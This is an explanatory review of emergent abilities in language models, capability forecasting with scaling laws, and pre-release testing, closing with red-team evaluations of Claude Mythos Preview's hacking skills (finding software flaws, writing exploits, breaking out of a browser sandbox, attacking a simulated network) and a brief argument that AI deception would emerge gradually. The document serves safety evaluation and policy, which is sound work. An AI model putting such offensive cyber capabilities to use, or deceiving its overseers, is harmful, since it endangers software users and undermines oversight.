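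Models still have the abilities under this explanation, since a model that solves a problem by combining remembered facts with a pattern in the prompt has solved it. Most of the abilities on the 2022 list came from few-shot prompting, so what Wei and colleagues measured already included in-context learning. Lu and colleagues do challenge the idea that a model gains many separate skills, each one a surprise. If they are right, one general improvement in in-context learning could raise scores on many tasks at about the same time. That improvement would still need explaining, since Brown and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from examples.

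Havlík rejects the conclusion that the abilities are not emergent. He argues that the prompt is an integral part of how a network works, and that nothing at the level of neurons separates an example from a question. On this view, whatever the network does with its input is an emergent property of the whole. That definition seems too broad to settle the dispute, because it would make every ability emergent, including those that improve steadily. Researchers can also measure what the examples contribute by removing them, and Zhao recommends doing so before anyone claims an ability has emerged.

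### Which senses of emergence the results support

The 2022 definition fits Muşat's chains best, because a model with too few layers cannot do the task. The loss thresholds weaken the definition as a claim about size, since a small model can partly make up for its size with more data. The experiments with seeds weaken it further, because some small models succeed where others of the same size fail.

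The evidence for sharp jumps is strongest within a single training run, especially in the Pythia models. It is weaker across model sizes, where Du and colleagues found that improvement starts at a definite point but is gradual, and where averaging over many seeds smooths out some of the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. The attention heads in Pythia are a good example of a real internal change, and they support using "emergence" to mean something qualitatively new.

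Lu and colleagues mainly weaken the claim that models gain abilities nobody trained them for, because they trace many of these abilities to a few general ones that training produces.

These experiments give mixed support to the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. On benchmarks where scores stay flat even under continuous metrics, a forecaster would have no trend to extend. Because of the clusters, even someone who knew exactly how size affects an ability might be able to give only a probability that the next model will have it. But that probability often changes gradually, and although induction heads form suddenly, researchers can calculate when they will form from the training settings.

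## Forecasting what a model will be able to do

An ability can appear suddenly but at a predictable time, as induction heads do, or develop gradually and still surprise everyone. Measuring how well people predict abilities requires predictions they made before they knew the result. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with a delivery robot that fails to reach its destination. Being able to explain the failure afterwards doesn't mean that anyone could have anticipated it.

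### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a large body of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor,

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

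OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. On average, its logarithm followed another power law:

−(mean of log pass rate) = α / C^k

where α and k are positive constants. The formula p^L, for getting L tokens in a row right, helps to explain why this works, because minus its logarithm is L times the loss per token. If that loss follows a power law, so does this quantity, and a forecaster can extend it even while the pass rate itself looks flat.

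The forecast is sensitive to the exponent k. Suppose a small model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time. With a thousand times the compute, the formula gives a pass rate of 31 per cent if k is 0.20 and 44 per cent if k is 0.25.

OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's coding performance before training ended, using only information from before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

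The problems OpenAI left out matter most for safety. The method needs a nonzero pass rate for every small model, so it covers only problems that each of them solved at least once in many attempts. A success rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts to detect reliably. If small models don't show an ability at all, there are no successes to extrapolate from.

Forecasts can also be wrong when earlier models show a clear trend. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the tester describes a bet and how it turned out, then asks whether the person was right to take it. The model should judge by the odds, but larger models had increasingly judged by the outcome. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so a forecast extrapolated from the earlier scores would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

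### From compute to loss to score

Developers often forecast a task score in two steps. They train a series of small models and fit a scaling law to their loss. Then they plot the same models' scores on the task against their loss and fit a second curve, such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

For the planned amount of compute, the first curve gives the expected loss and the second converts it into a score.

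The second step is usually the weaker one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues examined the 28 of 46 tasks that did not improve smoothly. On some tasks, scores fell as loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, they were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

The results also depended on choices that seem minor, such as which text a forecaster uses to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, which collection looked better for a question-answering task depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or computer code. On the same test of common sense, one research group found that scores rose and fell, while another found that they improved cleanly. The groups' methods differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices.

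A careful forecaster could probably predict more than the 18 of 46 tasks counted as smooth. That count includes only tasks that fit one simple type of curve, so it excludes a task that follows an S-shaped curve even if someone with the right formula could predict it. Another task seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models' losses were too similar. But a forecaster has to choose the formula before seeing the large model's score, and several formulas may fit the scores of a few small models equally well.

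Poorly tuned small models also make forecasts less accurate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings and found that 7.9 per cent brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent for a model with 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to underrate the smallest models the most, and the trend line fitted to their results will have the wrong slope.

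### How wrong answers spoil a forecast

Multiple-choice tests have their own problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and seven colleagues traced through each step of the scoring in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The team included all three researchers who had called emergence a mirage. They tested five model families on 12 benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

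A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, most of which are not among the listed options. The tester takes the probabilities of the options, divides each by their total, and marks the answer correct if the right option has the largest share. As models grow, the right option usually becomes more probable, but the wrong ones often do too, perhaps because a better model recognises what sort of answer the question calls for. An invented question with two options shows what can happen:

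| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.1% | 1% |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.05% | 2% |
| Right option's share of the two | 67% | 33% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns the right answer ten times the probability that the smaller model does, but it still scores no point. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the first row perfectly and still got the score wrong.

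The effect was large on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. For about 90 per cent of the questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. That fell to about 40 per cent of questions when the researchers divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options. Using the resulting shares to mark answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

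The Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation, because it is calculated from the same shares. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump without making the score much easier to predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong options affects accuracy only if one of them is a close rival to the right answer. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, but they have not shown that this would work. The problem is specific to multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't affect forecasts of whether a model will write working malware, though those forecasts have other difficulties.

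### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

A single developer rarely has more than a few comparable models, but the public has access to hundreds. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 such models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97 per cent.

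Let S be a model's position on these three measures. Within a family f,

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

so each measure rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, which is why comparing them by compute alone works badly. For a harder task, the forecaster fits

score ≈ σ(β · S + α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises and levels off near one.

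Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and used it to predict the other 30. They tested it on BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With this many models, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves, and the forecasts were often accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them about four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data.

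The method also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. But the prediction required GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it couldn't have been made before the model existed. Once a model exists, the method lets a developer run cheap benchmarks instead of an expensive agent test. A developer planning a new model would first have to predict its benchmark scores from compute, and any error in those scores would carry over into the forecast of its performance as an agent.

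### Abilities that small models do not show

An ability is hardest to forecast when every existing model scores at chance on it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case by fine-tuning weak models on the task. A fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it appears in even weaker ones.

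They described the score as flat until the loss L falls below a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data and fits both formulas together. The forecaster then reduces D, the amount of fine-tuning data, to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model will gain the ability without fine-tuning.

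Snell and colleagues fitted this to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, they could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a grammar test called CoLA, and only 1.9 on a test of common sense.

These leads are short, because Bowman wrote of new models at five to ten times the scale of their predecessors, and even a fourfold lead may not reach the next generation. The standard for success was also fairly generous, since a prediction counted if it came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, reducing a loss of 2 by 0.1 takes nearly three times the compute. Many predictions were closer than that, but a "successful" one could still have been wrong about the compute by more than the lead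 on the common-sense test.

In a trial on harder programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody can check the prediction. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a latent ability.

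A newer method forecasts much further ahead. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the tasks easier instead of training the models on them. One kind of hint shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words masked. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model influences the choice of each token. The forecaster can increase the amount of help, H, continuously from zero.

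More help affected scores in much the same way as more compute, so the researchers fitted both in one formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

Here L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and F is a floor for models that have not yet started to improve. A small model with a large hint stands in for a larger model without one. Entering the larger model's compute and setting H to zero gives the forecast of its performance.

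The researchers tested this on GSM8K with Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, scores stayed near zero up to 10^22 FLOP. When the models could see half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7 per cent. Using hints from a teacher, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and predicted the 10^23 model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the law was fitted to models up to 10^22 FLOP.

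That is a thousandfold extrapolation, the same as OpenAI's for GPT-4's coding, but from models that could hardly do the task. It considerably weakens the claim that nobody can forecast an ability while scores are flat. However, the large Delphi model already existed, so the forecast was tested on withheld results rather than on a future model. The method also needs worked solutions, and the teacher in this test was a model that had the solution in its prompt. Textbook math problems come with solutions, but someone would have to write them for a new kind of cyberattack, and nobody could write them for an ability that nobody has thought of.

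Worked solutions are useful for forecasting even without hints. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well models predicted each token of an expert's solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps well. A combination of several such measurements predicted the ranking of 18 models on unfamiliar reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. When they used early copies of a model to forecast its accuracy after 18 times as much compute, their error was about half that of existing methods.

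### Warnings during a training run

All these methods predict the result of a typical run, but an ability can appear earlier or later in runs that differ only in their random seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the timing in each run. He trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds, and recorded when each became able to continue a repeated sequence, the skill that induction heads provide. This happened between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, whereas a formula based on training settings would predict the same step for all 30.

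Before induction heads form, another attention head starts to focus on the previous token, and Howe used this as a warning sign. It appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, a lead of about 15 per cent, and the runs showed it in almost exactly the order in which they later gained the ability. The loss curve ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the change was practically under way. After calibrating the forecast on half the runs, Howe predicted a 300-step window for each of the other 15, and the ability appeared within it every time.

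A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. Howe trained more models that could not learn the skill, because either their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer, and none of them triggered a warning. He then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a different reason. All ten models that could not learn the skill in this language triggered false alarms. Requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour as well as the internal sign eliminated these false alarms.

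The time between the warning and the ability depends on the training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. But across 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came. Howe then predicted that this ratio would fall between 1.11 and 1.36 in five new runs with a different learning rate, and it did in all five. If the same ratio held for a large model, a warning on day 50 of training would put the ability around day 60, and probably between days 56 and 68. That would be enough time to prepare a test or pause the run.

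There is little reason yet to expect the same ratio in a large model. The experiment used two-layer networks and covered one ability whose precursor was already known, but most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. A frontier developer also trains its model once, so it can't calibrate an alarm on dozens of similar runs. Howe acknowledges these gaps and suggests that developers could start by training models that can't gain a particular ability, to measure how often their alarms are false.

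### Trends over time

Outsiders usually don't know how much compute a new model used, so they often plot ability against release date. That trend reflects better algorithms, data and prompting as well as larger training runs. A scaling law holds algorithms, data and prompting fixed, so it predicts the results of a planned run more precisely but doesn't account for improvements in method.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index so that it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a version built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that line and Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. An analyst who had extended the line would have correctly predicted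 that models would get better at hacking, but would have expected them to reach a given level several months later than they did, which is a serious error for a company that needs those months to patch its software.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on the rate, because over 14 months the horizon grows fourfold if it doubles every seven months and about elevenfold if it doubles every four.

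A general trend gives some evidence about a particular dangerous ability. Ruan and colleagues found that a single measure accounted for most of the differences between models, so a model that is much better overall will probably be better at most specific things too. That is a good reason to prepare tests and safeguards before a large improvement arrives, but the trend is much weaker evidence about when a particular ability will become dangerous.

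An average across benchmarks can hide a sudden jump in one capability. If a plain average covers 15 benchmarks and the score on one rises from zero to 90 per cent, the average rises by only 6 points. Even a specialised index can leave out important skills. Epoch AI's cyber index mostly measures how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find the flaw, but models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. The index could therefore rise steeply without showing whether models had become better at finding them.

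Two models with the same average score can also differ in where they succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same overall performance of 62.5 per cent, though one struggles on winding roads and another in fog. A passenger about to cross a foggy mountain needs to know which system struggles in fog. Similarly, a time horizon of several hours on software tasks is poor evidence about whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work with a virus.

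A developer worried about one ability can track it directly. Lyptus Research, for example, has estimated time horizons for cybersecurity. But a narrower trend is based on fewer tests, and someone has to decide to track the ability first.

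## What the metric dispute changes in the case for testing

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the best-known jumps, a developer has less reason to fear that its next model will suddenly gain an ability the last one showed no sign of. This affects how often the developer should test and how it should score the tests. It has much less effect on whether it should test at all, because most of the argument for testing doesn't depend on how abilities develop as models grow.

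### Which premises the critique affects

The critique mainly affects the first premise, that nobody can reliably forecast which abilities a new model will have. Wei and colleagues reached that conclusion because the small models' scores gave them no trend to extend. If exact-match scoring hid some ability in those models, a forecaster does have a trend to extend. But even without sharp jumps, forecasts can fail because the forecaster picks the wrong metric, is unlucky in how a particular training run turns out, or never thinks of the ability. CSET concludes that we can't predict capabilities "that we didn't think to measure in the first place", and a smoother metric doesn't help predict those.

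The critique doesn't affect whether some abilities are dangerous or whether a developer can recall published weights. It also doesn't weaken most of the evidence that abilities can go unnoticed in a trained model. For example, step-by-step prompting improved a model's arithmetic without any change to its weights or to the scoring rule.

If anything, the experiments on GPT-3 strengthen the premise about unnoticed abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even the smallest version could do four-digit addition better than chance, which a short test scored by exact match would probably have missed. Someone who tested for a dangerous ability the same way might report that a model lacks it, when the model has it but usually fails. This weakens the premise that tests reveal enough to change a decision, although better scoring can fix part of the problem.

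The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warns that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This ability was latent, because the improvement came from a different prompt rather than a larger model. The example supports testing for a reason that the critics of emergence never disputed. Bengio and colleagues take no side in the dispute, writing that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are and that nobody can yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

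### Four combinations of sharpness and predictability

An ability can develop sharply or gradually, and forecasters may or may not be able to predict it. Each combination favours a different policy.

| How the ability develops | Can forecasters predict it? | Policy this favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharply | No | Tests after every training run | The last model's results give no warning about the next one |
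| Gradually | No | Tests at intervals | A weak version of the ability appears first |
| Sharply | Yes | Conditions set before training | The developer knows roughly when to expect the ability but won't have a weak version to practise on |
| Gradually | Yes | Tests that only confirm a forecast | The developer mainly needs to know whether the forecast was wrong |

Someone who accepts the critique should move many abilities from the first row to the second. An ability belongs in the last row only if a forecaster has also chosen the right metric in advance and predicted the results correctly. OpenAI did this for most of GPT-4's coding results, but nobody has published a comparable record for dangerous abilities.

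Before training a model, developers can make if-then commitments, agreeing to apply specific safety measures if the model crosses a capability threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues warn that without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to undermine voluntary restraint.

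*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends combining these policies in public institutions that use AI. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, and the institution would review its arrangements every three or six months. Xavier hasn't tested the scheme, but it has the advantage of not relying on any single forecast of AI progress.

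Before a dangerous ability appears, nobody can be sure which row of the table it belongs in. Testing every model for an ability that turns out to develop gradually wastes some time and money, but a developer that tests only occasionally for one that develops sharply may release a dangerous model. For the most severe harms, it therefore seems reasonable to start by testing after every training run and relax the tests once forecasts for that ability have proved accurate.

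These policies also depend on testers already knowing how to draw out the ability, so a developer would still need to retest released models as prompts and scaffolds improve.

### How gradual progress can make a task dangerous

The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain away sudden jumps can also support testing. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same at every step.

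| Success per step | Success on the whole attack | Chance of at least one success in ten tries | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 3,067 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 25% | 105 |
| 80% | 11% | 68% | 27 |
| 90% | 35% | 99% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% | 4 |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 80 to 90 and then 95 per cent, it goes from completing about one attack in nine to completing most of them. The score per step rises by ten points and then by five, while success on the whole attack rises by 24 points and then by 25. A developer tracking a smooth metric such as the score per step could therefore see progress slowing down while the model became dangerous.

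The level at which a model becomes dangerous depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Someone who can try ten times without being caught has a 68 per cent chance of success with a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who has only one try before the defenders notice needs a much better model for the same chance. The 68 per cent figure assumes that failures are independent, so it is too high if the model keeps making the same mistake.

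Gradual improvement gives a warning only if someone trains and tests models of intermediate size. With the exponent of −0.5 used earlier to illustrate the formula, a model would have to be about 19 times larger to raise its success rate on each step from 80 to 95 per cent. A developer that went straight to the largest model would see only the jump, but one that tested after every fourfold increase in size would see the attack succeed 11, 33 and then 57 per cent of the time, and would have two chances to act along the way.

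Real tasks roughly follow this pattern. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best models completed half of software tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, but fewer than a quarter of those that take four hours. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, a 50 per cent success rate at 2.5 hours would imply 33 per cent at four hours and 80 per cent at 48 minutes. The formula therefore overestimates success on both shorter and longer tasks, although it correctly predicts that success falls quickly as tasks get longer.

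### What the sceptics gain

Schaeffer and colleagues don't discuss licensing or release. They begin by explaining that emergence matters for safety because larger models might one day gain dangerous capabilities "without warning". Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, cites their paper as a source for this worry.

Koyejo and Schaeffer were more reassuring in interviews than in their paper. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Stanford HAI presented the research as a reason to dismiss the fear in the pause letter, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

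In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) applies the critique to safety. He describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter hid in the closet and told her three-year-old brother to say she was in the bathroom. Ng could hear her whispering the plan, and his son's acting was terrible. He expects AI to learn deception just as gradually, which would leave people plenty of time to notice and stop it.

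Ng's confidence depends on developers continuing to test. He writes that there will be time to spot problems "as long as we keep performing red-teaming exercises" and monitoring systems as they develop, which is an argument for testing at intervals. His own example of AlphaGo also shows why someone has to check, because the program surprised the public when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, even though computers had been getting better at Go for years.

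Capabilities that improve gradually with model size can still improve quickly over time. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than tenfold in two years. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so a legislature could see every intermediate result and still act too late.

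Still, the sceptics have a good case against the broadest rules. The main reason to license every frontier developer, or to delay every release, is that nobody can tell in advance which models will be dangerous. If forecasts were reliable, a regulator could concentrate on the few models likely to cross a threshold and spare the others the delay.

Governments can already delay releases to address a known danger. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. People had been tracking models' hacking skills for some time, so the case for those restrictions didn't depend on abilities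 appearing without warning.

The metric dispute has also weakened some of the best-known evidence for the fear that models will suddenly gain unimagined powers, such as the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. Some jumps remain when the metric changes, as Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, pointed out to Quanta. But the clearest cases involve tasks like phonetic spelling and copying a series of numbers. They are weak evidence that a model that can't plan a cyberattack will be followed by one that plans it well.

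Nolfi gives another reason to doubt that models will gain unimaginable abilities. Which abilities a particular model will develop may be unpredictable, but he expects any model trained to predict human text to acquire only the kinds of ability that people have. If he is right, testers could work from a list of known human skills. This would not make the models safe, since Nolfi accepts that they could exceed human performance.

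Nolfi's argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. He contrasts language models with systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which can find solutions no person has thought of. Developers have since trained language models partly in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learned from millions of their own chains of reasoning, in subjects where a program can check the answer. A list of human skills is still a sensible place for testers to start, but it is now less likely to be complete.

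Forecasts haven't yet been accurate enough to justify dropping the tests. CSET reports that predictions made in Steinhardt's forecasting competitions in 2022 were much more accurate than those made in 2021, but it calls the overall record decidedly mixed and recommends more research on both prediction and measurement.

Better forecasts could also make tests more useful. CSET notes that researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. If a developer can predict that its next model will be much better at biology, it can have such a trial ready before training ends.

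### Scoring tests for earlier warning

Schaeffer and colleagues advise researchers who want to forecast progress to use continuous metrics or collect a lot of data. The same advice applies to tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose the model in the ten-step example gets each step right half the time. A tester who counts only completed attacks would need about 3,000 attempts to have a good chance of seeing one success, but could estimate the 50 per cent rate from a few dozen attempts by scoring each step.

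Partial credit takes care on a task with several steps, because if the model fails at step two, the tester learns nothing about the later steps. One solution is to start the model at each step in turn, with the earlier steps already completed. This shows which steps the model could do if it got that far, or if a person helped it past the difficult part.

The tester should also report the steps separately, because an average can hide a single step that causes most of the failures. A model that gets every step right 90 per cent of the time completes 35 per cent of attacks. A model that gets nine steps right 99 per cent of the time and the tenth 10 per cent of the time has almost the same average, but completes only 9 per cent. If its successor gets the tenth step right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete 82 per cent of attacks, while the average score per step rises by only eight points.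 Someone who saw only the average would not know that the earlier model needed to improve at just one step to complete most attacks.

The choice of questions matters as well as the scoring. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can often answer multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. The Brier score can't correct for this, because a model that finds the right option by a shortcut will also give it a high probability. For dangerous abilities, giving partial credit for stages of a realistic task is probably better than computing a smooth score from multiple-choice questions.

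More sensitive tests will also produce more false alarms, just as a search through thousands of benchmark curves turns up some flukes. A developer that checks 200 abilities, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about ten false alarms even if nothing has changed. Retesting each flagged ability with new questions would reduce that to about one every two rounds, with little extra testing.

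Developers deciding whether to release a model also need the all-or-nothing score, because an attack that nearly works may do no harm. The partial score is more useful for deciding when to prepare safeguards and how soon to test again. If developers keep the full test outputs, they can calculate both scores, and can rescore old models when someone thinks of a better metric. Publishing a model's attempts at a cyberattack would be unwise, but a developer could share them with a government testing institute.

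## What tests before release find and what they miss

In 2023, advocates of testing before release mostly had to assume that tests would reveal enough to change a developer's decision. In April 2026, Anthropic tested a new model, learned that it was exceptionally good at hacking, and decided not to offer it to the public. This is probably the clearest case so far of a test working as advocates had hoped. Work on the same model also shows how easily testers can underestimate a model's capabilities.

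### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and reported either a flaw, with a demonstration, or that there was none. The researchers ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check whether each reported flaw was real and important.

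They found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would let an attacker crash other people's machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it and produced several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although security researchers routinely feed such programs millions of random files to try to make them crash.

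An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't allow. Mythos Preview improved most on earlier models at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

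The figure of 181 Firefox exploits is less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the test left out some of the browser's defences and that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models when the researchers removed those two flaws.

Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of these skills. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for security work only, so that they could fix flaws before other developers had similar models. Anthropic's written policy on catastrophic risks did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision depended on someone judging the results too worrying. The case is therefore good evidence that a test can change what a developer does, but weaker evidence for relying on commitments that a developer writes in advance.

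### What the British government's testers found

A company can gain publicity by announcing that its model is too dangerous to release, so it matters that outsiders tested Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level versions, which no model could complete before April 2025.

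The second kind is closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

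Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate is 30 per cent, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no complete attack.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access to them. The institute can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

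### Whether it was a jump

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws that appeared after the April announcement. The table compares them with the earlier results.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox | 2 | 181 |
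| Flaws exploited in ExploitGym | 15 | 157 |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones", in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |

The change looks enormous on the first three measures, which require complete success, and more like steady progress on the last two, which give credit for partial or easier work. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of metric artifacts roughly predicts this pattern. A tester who had tracked the average number of steps completed would have known that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the attack, and might have expected a successor to finish it.

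Scores can still jump on tests that give partial credit. Another benchmark, ExploitBench, divides the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. All the models Cheng and colleagues compared could trigger the flaws, and Opus 4.6 and later models could also gain some control inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of memory in the browser. Only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox. It then ran code of its choice in 21 of 41 cases, while no other model ever did this in the same setup. By contrast, on a test of stealing simulated money from flawed financial programs, Mythos Preview took $35 million and the next best model took $20 million. Cheng and colleagues found that this result fitted the rapid trend of Anthropic's recent models.

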